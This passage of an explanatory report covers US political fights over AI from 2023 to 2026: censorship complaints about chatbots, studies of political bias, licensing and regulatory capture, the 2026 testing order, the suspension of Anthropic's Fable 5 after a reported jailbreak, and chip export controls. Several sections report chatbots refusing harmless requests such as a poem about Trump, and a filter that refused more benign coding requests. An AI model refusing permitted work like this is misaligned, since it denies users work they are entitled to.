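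In June 2024 three Republican senators, including JD Vance, wrote to Google to ask how it had trained Gemini. *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), published by Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, included a quotation that linked the affair to "climate alarmism, wokeism and draconian COVID lockdowns", so even readers who knew nothing about image generators could tell which side to take. In the letter, which her office also published, the senators asked whether Google would put factual accuracy ahead of "ideological viewpoints".

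Representative Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, made an accusation closer to the constitutional meaning of censorship. He wanted to know whether the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies to suppress speech, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. If officials had forced a company to add a refusal, the refusal would no longer be simply the company's own choice. Jordan wrote to sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic, on 13 March 2025, according to a committee list, and asked for five years of messages about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called the letters subpoenas,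 which are legally binding, but the committee listed them as requests for information.

The sixteen companies that received letters in the censorship inquiry were the same ones that had signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety in 2023 and 2024. Those commitments covered testing for biological and cyber risks as well as bias. Musk's xAI, which hadn't signed, received no letter. A year later, xAI and OpenAI were among ten companies in a separate inquiry by Jordan into censorship by foreign governments, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

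In July 2025, the month of Trump's order on "woke AI", Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, used the word "censorship" for answers chatbots had given about Trump. Someone had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last. Bailey's office quoted him as promising to fight "this new wave of censorship targeted at our President", and he threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with claims of deceptive business practices.

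These chatbots had answered the question, and Bailey objected to the answer. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that his complaint was the logical opposite of Jordan's, because he seemed to want companies to restrict their chatbots more when the subject was Trump. By then, "censorship" could mean a refusal, a slanted answer or government pressure on a company. Bailey, a government official, was himself pressuring companies over their chatbots' answers.

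### Measuring slant

Conservatives complain about ChatGPT's refusals, but also that the answers it does give lean left. Researchers started testing this almost immediately. In January 2023, a team from the Technical University of Munich and the University of Hamburg asked ChatGPT whether it agreed with statements from online voting quizzes and concluded that it had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", according to Brookings. Researchers at Brookings ran their own test that April, using new chats and checking whether the order of the questions mattered, and also got answers that often leaned left. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite several later studies with similar results for the United States. They also mention research that found gender and racial bias in models' summaries of political news, which is closer to what Democrats complain about.

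The main objection is that hardly anyone uses a chatbot this way. People who want to understand a proposed TikTok ban don't ask for a one-word verdict, and a model that picks "agree" when forced to choose may set out both sides when it can answer freely. A Brookings author comparing ChatGPT with Google's Bard therefore asked about subjects people were likely to look up, including the ban, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Trump and Biden.

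The objection doesn't prove that ordinary answers are balanced, because a long answer can favor one side through what it leaves out or puts first, and a quiz would miss that. A quiz that forces an answer also can't measure refusals, so a high left-wing score isn't evidence that a model refuses conservatives more often.

OpenAI later tried a more realistic test. It wrote about 500 questions, with versions of each topic ranging from angrily conservative through neutral to angrily liberal, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. In October 2025 it reported 30% less bias than in earlier models and signs of bias in under 0.01% of real responses. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, replied that several studies since that August showed the problem was far from solved. The figure for real responses is less impressive than it looks,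 because it includes the many responses that have nothing to do with politics. Both figures also come from OpenAI's evaluation of its own models.

### Which refusals are censorship?

The serious case for calling refusals censorship is that a handful of companies make the chatbots most people use, which is a concern even without a plot against conservatives. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepted that no AI could be politically neutral, and asked Guynn what would happen if a chatbot replaced Google and Wikipedia as the place where people look things up. A company could then change what millions of people read on a subject by adjusting one model, and none of them would see the answer they might otherwise have had. A refusal can also stop people who rely on a chatbot to help them write from expressing a view at all.

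OpenAI has conceded much of this argument. It wrote in 2023 that making all the decisions about a model's limits by itself would break its promise to "avoid undue concentration of power". The danger exists on the right too. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) described how an owner can reward the answers he likes during fine-tuning, or add an ideological slant when training a smaller model on a larger one. Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked for Musk at Twitter, told Axios that other companies were already having such conversations and that Musk was just "dumb enough to say the quiet part out loud".

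In early 2023, Semafor argued that ChatGPT's answers were politically "about as consequential as a Magic 8 Ball" because the chatbot got so many basic facts wrong. That argument has become much weaker as the models have improved.

A better reply is that companies may choose what they publish. A magazine that turns down a poem hasn't censored the poet, and a law forcing Google to praise a politician would be a much clearer attack on free speech than Gemini's silence. This argument covers every refusal a company chooses freely, including silly ones, but it shows only that the company has a right to refuse, not that the refusal is fair or sensible. It also fails if the government is behind the refusal, so Jordan's question was reasonable, whatever the documents turn out to contain.

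Other refusals can be defended as preventing harm. If a chatbot really could help someone make a virus more contagious, the possible deaths matter far more than the inconvenience to the person who asked. But few of the refusals that angered people can be defended this way. A poem about Trump or a picture of a white Viking would have endangered nobody. Slurs and insulting jokes are harder cases because they can hurt people, but the harm is much smaller and people disagree about it along political lines.

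Competition is a good remedy for political slant. If ChatGPT won't write a poem, Grok may, and a reader can compare their answers about a senator. But competition weakens refusals to help with dangerous biology, because a person needs only one capable model that will help. Michael Cohen, a safety researcher at Oxford, made a similar point about Musk's attack on "Closed AI" when he told TIME he was glad that people couldn't make a nuclear weapon in their basement for $10,000.

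People can regard political refusals as censorship without opposing refusals on pathogens. xAI, for example, introduced Grok as the chatbot that answers questions others reject, but in September 2026 it advertised an outside evaluation which found that Grok 4.6 refused dangerous biology requests more reliably than any other leading system.

### Public opinion after the controversies

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ran the American part of their survey from 1 to 6 March 2024, less than two weeks after Google's pause. Supporters of the Democratic Party, and of the Green Party in Germany, attached more importance than other respondents to all four features in the survey: accuracy, safety, reducing bias and promoting positive social values. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think this reflects signals from party leaders. It could equally reflect older differences in values, since a single survey can't show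 whether the signals or the values came first.

Party was more strongly linked to support for reducing bias in Germany than in the United States, even though the subject was less politicised in Germany. If the row over Gemini had quickly turned Republicans against efforts to reduce bias, we might have expected a particularly large party difference in the United States. However, there was no earlier survey to compare with, and respondents were rating what they wanted when choosing an AI service, with no mention of refusals or censorship. Many of them may never have heard of the Gemini images. Views also differed between men and women, with women rating safety about half a point higher on the seven-point scale.

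The evidence on accusations of bias is stronger. In their experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison gave some people a mild warning that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on data skewed towards the other party's sources. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The mild warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 23% and the strong one by 28%. Without a warning, 34% of people completely abandoned their economic misconception after talking to ChatGPT, compared with 22% of those who saw the strong warning.

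People who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more, as people tend to do when defending their side. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and slightly less trusting of chatbots in general. The conversations were about economics, so the loss of trust might not extend to refusals of dangerous requests, which involve no attempt to persuade.

Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, as one would expect after three years of complaints about "woke AI". But the warnings made people in both parties more suspicious, and the strong warning made ChatGPT less persuasive to both, with no statistically significant difference between the parties.

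## How did licensing and government testing come to be seen as threats to liberty?

The AI industry brought the idea of licensing AI to Washington. On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain capability level, The Washington Times (2023) reported. He proposed a US or global agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most powerful systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).

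The other two witnesses disagreed about what the government should control. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, compared the regulator he wanted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before companies can sell them. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for rules on specific uses of AI rather than on the technology itself, according to the Associated Press's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023). Under her approach, a company could build any model, but a bank that used one to turn down loans would have to follow rules about lending.

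Licensing was not yet a partisan issue in 2023. That September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chairman and senior Republican of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, published a joint framework for regulating AI. It would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of AI for sensitive uses such as facial recognition, to get a licence from an independent oversight body, but Congress never passed it.

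The purpose of a licence was less clear. Altman talked about tools that could manipulate people or help them make biological weapons. Blumenthal opened the hearing by talking about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and "the deepening of societal inequalities" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Anyone who disliked the idea of officials policing disinformation therefore had reason from the first day to wonder what a licensing agency would look for.

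### The charge of regulatory capture

A licence can protect the companies that already have one. Suppose the tests, lawyers and delays cost $5 million for each model. OpenAI would hardly notice, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank might give up. Large companies can also send staff to help regulators write the tests, which may then suit their own products. It was reasonable to ask why a leading company was volunteering to be licensed.

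Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He condemned regulatory capture and cartels, and argued that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI could have prevented. He also listed the names under which, in his view, people had campaigned against technology for decades, including "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and ESG (environmental and social standards for companies, which many Republicans dislike). The list gave readers who already distrusted ESG a reason to distrust warnings about AI catastrophe, although the two have little to do with each other.

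In October 2025, David Sacks, another venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

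The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei answered the charge of capture by saying Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

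This is a good answer to the claim that licensing would crush a ten-person start-up, but it is less convincing for a well-funded challenger just below the threshold, which would take on the full cost of the rules just as it caught up with the leaders. Kahn adds that big restaurant chains cope with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. His example shows that a regulated market can be competitive, but opening a restaurant takes far less money than competing with the leading AI companies, which can require billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Amodei himself thinks the cost of computing tends to concentrate economic power in AI.

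The two sides spend a lot of time questioning each other's motives, but this does very little to settle who is right. Anthropic could profit from a rule that also prevents a disaster, and Andreessen's investments don't make his warning false.

### Open models and permission to publish

Licensing is hardest to combine with open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so they can withdraw a model within hours. A developer that has published the weights can't recall the copies. A licence that requires the developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model therefore amounts to a ban on open release.

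Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. The simplest way is to exempt models below a certain level of capability. But once an open model has the capabilities that made a closed one dangerous, regulators must either restrict the open model too or accept that their rules have only delayed the danger.

The objection about liberty applies to closed models as well. A government that licenses models by the amount of computing that goes into them has to find out who is doing large amounts of computing, probably by making cloud companies report on their customers. It must also approve each model before the developer can publish it. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication, known as prior restraint, because an official can silence someone by delaying a decision. *A First Amendment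 Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that a licensing system for them should have free speech protections regardless.

Sacks made a more practical version of this objection. He warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. He also thought frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". Kahn replied that most people support licensing drivers, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on matters such as identifying AI-generated content. This only partly answers Sacks, because a labelling rule need not delay a model's release.

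Some critics of licensing still support regulation. Ball (2025), writing with Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models or uses. Officials could then check how a company manages its risks without having to approve each release.

### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some AI developers to report to the government, but they didn't need a licence and could release a model whatever its safety tests showed. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic, which was several times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights and the results of their safety tests. The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers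 who trained very large models.

Opponents could see the reporting duties as a first step towards a licence, since a government that collects test results may later want to act on them. The order also covered much besides frontier models, including civil rights, workers and discrimination. In 2024 the Republican platform promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform did not distinguish between the order's requirement to report the results of tests for biological weapons risks and its measures to prevent discrimination by software.

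Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. Companies no longer had to report, but some testing continued under voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had made with the government's AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) describes "nearly two years" of working with the US government to test models before release, a period that includes the order's repeal and the institute's renaming.

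In his Paris speech of February 2025, Vice President Vance also made the capture argument, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the incumbent. A complaint that economists and investors had made about many industries three years earlier was now a reason for the American government to distrust AI companies that asked for rules.

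Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the speech. The Labour government said the institute would focus on crime and national security, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change is hard to see as a conservative attack on safety testing because Labour made it, though ministers may have been considering Washington's views.

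When the American institute lost the word "safety" from its name that June, it kept its tests and gained the tasks of evaluating foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation of American companies. By then its parent agency had reportedly told outside research partners to drop "AI fairness" and prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Both governments thus moved away from bias as discrimination researchers understood it, but kept testing for catastrophic risks. The British institute and the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before Anthropic released the model in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

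### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration began to reconsider after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, floated a licensing system like the one the FDA uses for medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government access to models up to 90 days before release. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

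Trump signed the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, officials develop a classified test of a model's hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

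The order describes all this as voluntary and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration gave up little with that disclaimer, because it could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* makes this point and also corrects press reports of a 30-day wait before public release. The 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no deadline for releasing it to everyone else.

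Companies can also capture a voluntary system, and those invited to take part could form the kind of cartel that Andreessen had warned of under compulsory regulation. Just Security argues that large AI companies might welcome the order's voluntary system because they would help write the rules and choose who gets early access. A smaller company with no contacts in the White House might never become a trusted partner. ScheerPost's *The AI Cartel* (2026) describes a similar complaint from the economist Jeffrey Wernick, who objects to classified thresholds and privileged partnerships. He considers the order more dangerous because it denies creating a licence.

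### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and a day later Amodei called for compulsory tests in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay explains that he had favoured only transparency rules in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly which risks would appear or how to test for them. Now he wanted outside testers to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model with unacceptable risks, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* complained that his fears would "conveniently crush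 his competition".

On 12 June, two days after the essay, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

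The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Sacks said the bypass Amazon's researchers had found made a "cyber weapon" usable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico quotation in which a senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

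Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome. If the results are right, keeping Fable 5 offline didn't deprive attackers of much.

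The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also agreed to report security risks and work with the government on the release of current and future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

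### Is it a licence?

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman, who had proposed licensing three years earlier, announced this as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the threat of export controls has made the voluntary programme compulsory. It also argues that the steps together amount to a licence, even though no single step created one.

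The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank, but conservatives have made the same argument. One is Dean Ball, the main staff author of Trump's AI Action Plan according to Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball called the system "de facto involuntary licensing". His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a licence. He also argued that each week of delay matters because a frontier model earns good money for only a few months before rivals catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026).

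The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC that it doesn't approve releases by private companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But the report also cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models.

The argument for a de facto licence rests mainly on two launches. Anthropic lost its models after an alleged refusal, and OpenAI complied with a request two weeks later. OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic, but it may also have agreed with the government about the risk or wanted to stay on good terms. A case in which a company ignored such a request and released its model anyway would test the argument better.

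The written framework might have settled the question, but the administration finished it in August without publishing it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret in September. Techdirt, citing Axios, reported that officials had given leading companies an overview and left open models out of the framework. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent judgements.

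### The 2023 and 2026 rules compared

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order and framework, 2026 | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act, for the reporting duties | No specific statute | Export control law |
| Coverage | Future models above 10²⁶ operations; large computing clusters | Models that reach a classified level of hacking ability | Two named models |
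| Duty | Report plans, security and test results | None on paper | Get a licence before giving foreigners access |
| Transparency | Public threshold and duties | Public order; secret threshold and framework | Confidential letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June |
| Appeal | No release decision to appeal; the courts for other disputes | No procedure in the order | Negotiation or a lawsuit |

Both presidents relied on old security powers because Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Biden's critics complained that the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies, was a poor basis for requiring AI companies to report to the government. The legal basis for the Anthropic letter was also doubtful, and the letter went far beyond a reporting requirement. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the letter the first use of export controls on access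 to an AI model.

The letter relied on a power to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But people who use Fable 5 receive answers to their questions, not the model's weights, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a "release" of the model. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers, but under the department's earlier rules, merely potential access to technology is not a release.

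A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown (2026) warns that the government's interpretation could extend to many other cloud services. Trump's order offers no easier route to court because it states that it creates no enforceable rights, but that clause is standard in executive orders, and Biden's included one too. The bigger difference is that Biden's order did not give officials the power to approve or block releases.

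The new rules are narrower in one respect, because the NSA's test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore not qualify.

### Tool, author or target

If people had objected only to the tool, those who attacked licensing in 2023 would also have attacked the letter of June 2026. Some did. Ball criticised a system his former colleagues had built, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry yearned for Biden-style regulation. They had presumably found a published reporting duty easier to deal with than an unpredictable request.

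Sacks supported the letter in June, then went back to attacking a "DMV for AI" in August. He could argue that stopping one dangerous product in an emergency is different from making every product wait for approval. But the letter did require a licence, and by August the government was also vetting models with no known flaw. His position makes more sense if he cared who controlled the licence.

Trump's opponents also care about who imposes the controls. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. It objects to officials using secret discretion, especially under Trump, and fears they could demand political changes to a model's answers in return for permission to release it,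 much as conservatives had feared under Biden.

Some evidence also suggests that hostility to Anthropic influenced the decision. Defense Secretary Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, celebrated the letter as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, also had to delay a launch, so hostility to Anthropic can't explain the whole policy. It may explain why Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request.

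People who changed their minds between 2023 and 2026 were not necessarily hypocrites, because the models had changed too. A licence for GPT-4 would have guarded mostly against future dangers, whereas Mythos could already find and exploit serious software flaws. Amodei gave this reason for moving from supporting transparency to supporting compulsory testing, and officials who had once opposed new rules could give the same reason. This makes it hard to separate partisanship from a reasonable response to new evidence. If a Democratic president used the same kind of letter against Musk's xAI, the reactions of Sacks and the Center for American Progress would be a clearer test.

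## How did export controls on AI chips become a political dispute?

Before the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's models, it used that law mainly to keep AI chips out of China. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and in early 2025 the Californian company Nvidia had over 80% of the market for these chips, according to Fortune (2025). Model weights are easy to copy, but only a few companies can make the chips, so a government can try to decide who gets the chips.

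### Thresholds, licences and lists

The Biden administration introduced the main controls on 7 October 2022. An American company now needed a licence to sell China a chip above a certain performance level, or a computer containing one. The rules also covered the machines that make advanced chips, so that China couldn't produce its own. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials would normally refuse a licence to supply a Chinese-owned factory that made processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer. They would decide case by case on licences to supply multinationals' factories in China.

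The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, also keeps an Entity List of foreign buyers who face extra restrictions. The 2022 rules tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. The bureau could add other companies to the list if their government kept stopping American inspectors from checking where goods had gone.

Chip designers can avoid controls based on a performance threshold by keeping their chips below it. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded both a limit on calculating speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data more slowly. In July 2023 the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the administration to lower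 the data-exchange limit (Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Administration must strengthen export controls to maintain “technological edge” over Chinese military*, 2023). In October the department stopped exempting powerful chips that exchanged data slowly, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

### A lead over China, or a brake on dangerous AI

In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The bureau repeated that phrase when it explained the controls, according to Arnold & Porter (2022). The bureau's announcement focused on China's military, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance of its citizens.

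Another purpose of controls, for some supporters, is to slow dangerous AI development or at least know where it is happening. It is harder for anyone to train a dangerous model in secret if governments know where the large collections of chips are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of a later Biden rule, warns that advanced models could help people without specialist training design chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks.

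The two purposes often lead to the same policy towards China, but someone who mainly wants the US to stay ahead may still want OpenAI and Google to go as fast as possible. Chip controls could therefore attract Republicans who disliked every other proposal to restrain AI.

In 2022 and 2023, the party argument over export controls on AI chips was about whether Biden was too soft. In *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), the Semiconductor Industry Association said it understood the security goal and asked for targeted rules. In October 2023, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Mike Gallagher, a fellow Republican, accused the Commerce Department of failing to enforce the existing rules. Eleven days later, Biden's officials tightened the controls and McCaul welcomed the change, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement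 on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports* (2023).

### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy chips freely, about 120 countries faced caps, and adversaries such as China and Russia could buy none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The caps were meant to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries, but they also applied to friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel. According to the law firm Steptoe, the rule would also have created the first export controls on model weights.

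Companies had until May to comply, which left the decision to Trump. The Washington Times (2025) described the rule as an attempt to make the next administration work from Biden's blueprint.

NVIDIA attacked the rule the same day in a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. The statement mentioned Biden's administration or its rules four times, always as a threat, and Trump's first administration twice, as a model. Finkle also echoed the argument that such rules threaten liberty, writing of "bureaucratic control" over the design of American computers and complaining that the rule reached technology found in gaming PCs. He called the rule's anti-China purpose a disguise.

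Nvidia had commercial reasons, unrelated to party politics, to object to the diffusion rule. The 2022 controls had restricted sales to China, whereas the diffusion rule capped sales to most of the world, and Nvidia earned more abroad than at home. But after 20 January, a company that wanted the rule withdrawn had only to persuade Trump, and it made sense to present the rule to him as Biden's.

The Trump administration withdrew Biden's AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, accused Biden of imposing "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies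 on the American people". But the administration kept Biden's aim of restricting China, and on the same day the bureau warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips and against letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

### "Doomers" and Anthropic

Later in 2025, Jim Banks, a Republican senator, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed that chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia compared the idea to the diffusion rule, which it said had been based on "doomer science fiction". "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The rule did discuss catastrophic misuse, but it cited the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence, and Banks is better known for opposing China than for worrying about AI. Congress dropped the proposal from that year's defence bill.

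The label was easier to attach because Anthropic, the AI company best known for warning about catastrophe, supported the controls. In April 2025 it defended the diffusion rule and said smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, although Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

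Nvidia and Anthropic both had money at stake, since Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China and Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer of them. But most of the industry took Nvidia's side, including companies that compete with the same Chinese developers. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that industry groups representing the major AI companies lobbied against new controls in September 2026, with Anthropic a notable exception.

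### Trump's reversals

In April 2025, a month before withdrawing the diffusion rule, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence even for the H20, which halted sales. The administration promised in July to grant the licences and agreed in August to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Under his arrangement with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. This infuriated Republicans and others who wanted to deny Chinese developers computing power, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The tariff did not reduce any national security risk the chips posed.

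The bureau approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records marked them "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But he had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

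Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in one quarter before Nvidia stopped shipments in November, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The halt came a day after the government issued new export rules.

Democrats accused Trump of weakening the controls. During the Chinese president's visit to Washington in September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas, and described its own controls as the strictest in modern history. Both sides wanted to look tougher on China, whereas in the argument over licensing, politicians accuse each other of controlling too much.

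### Do the controls work?

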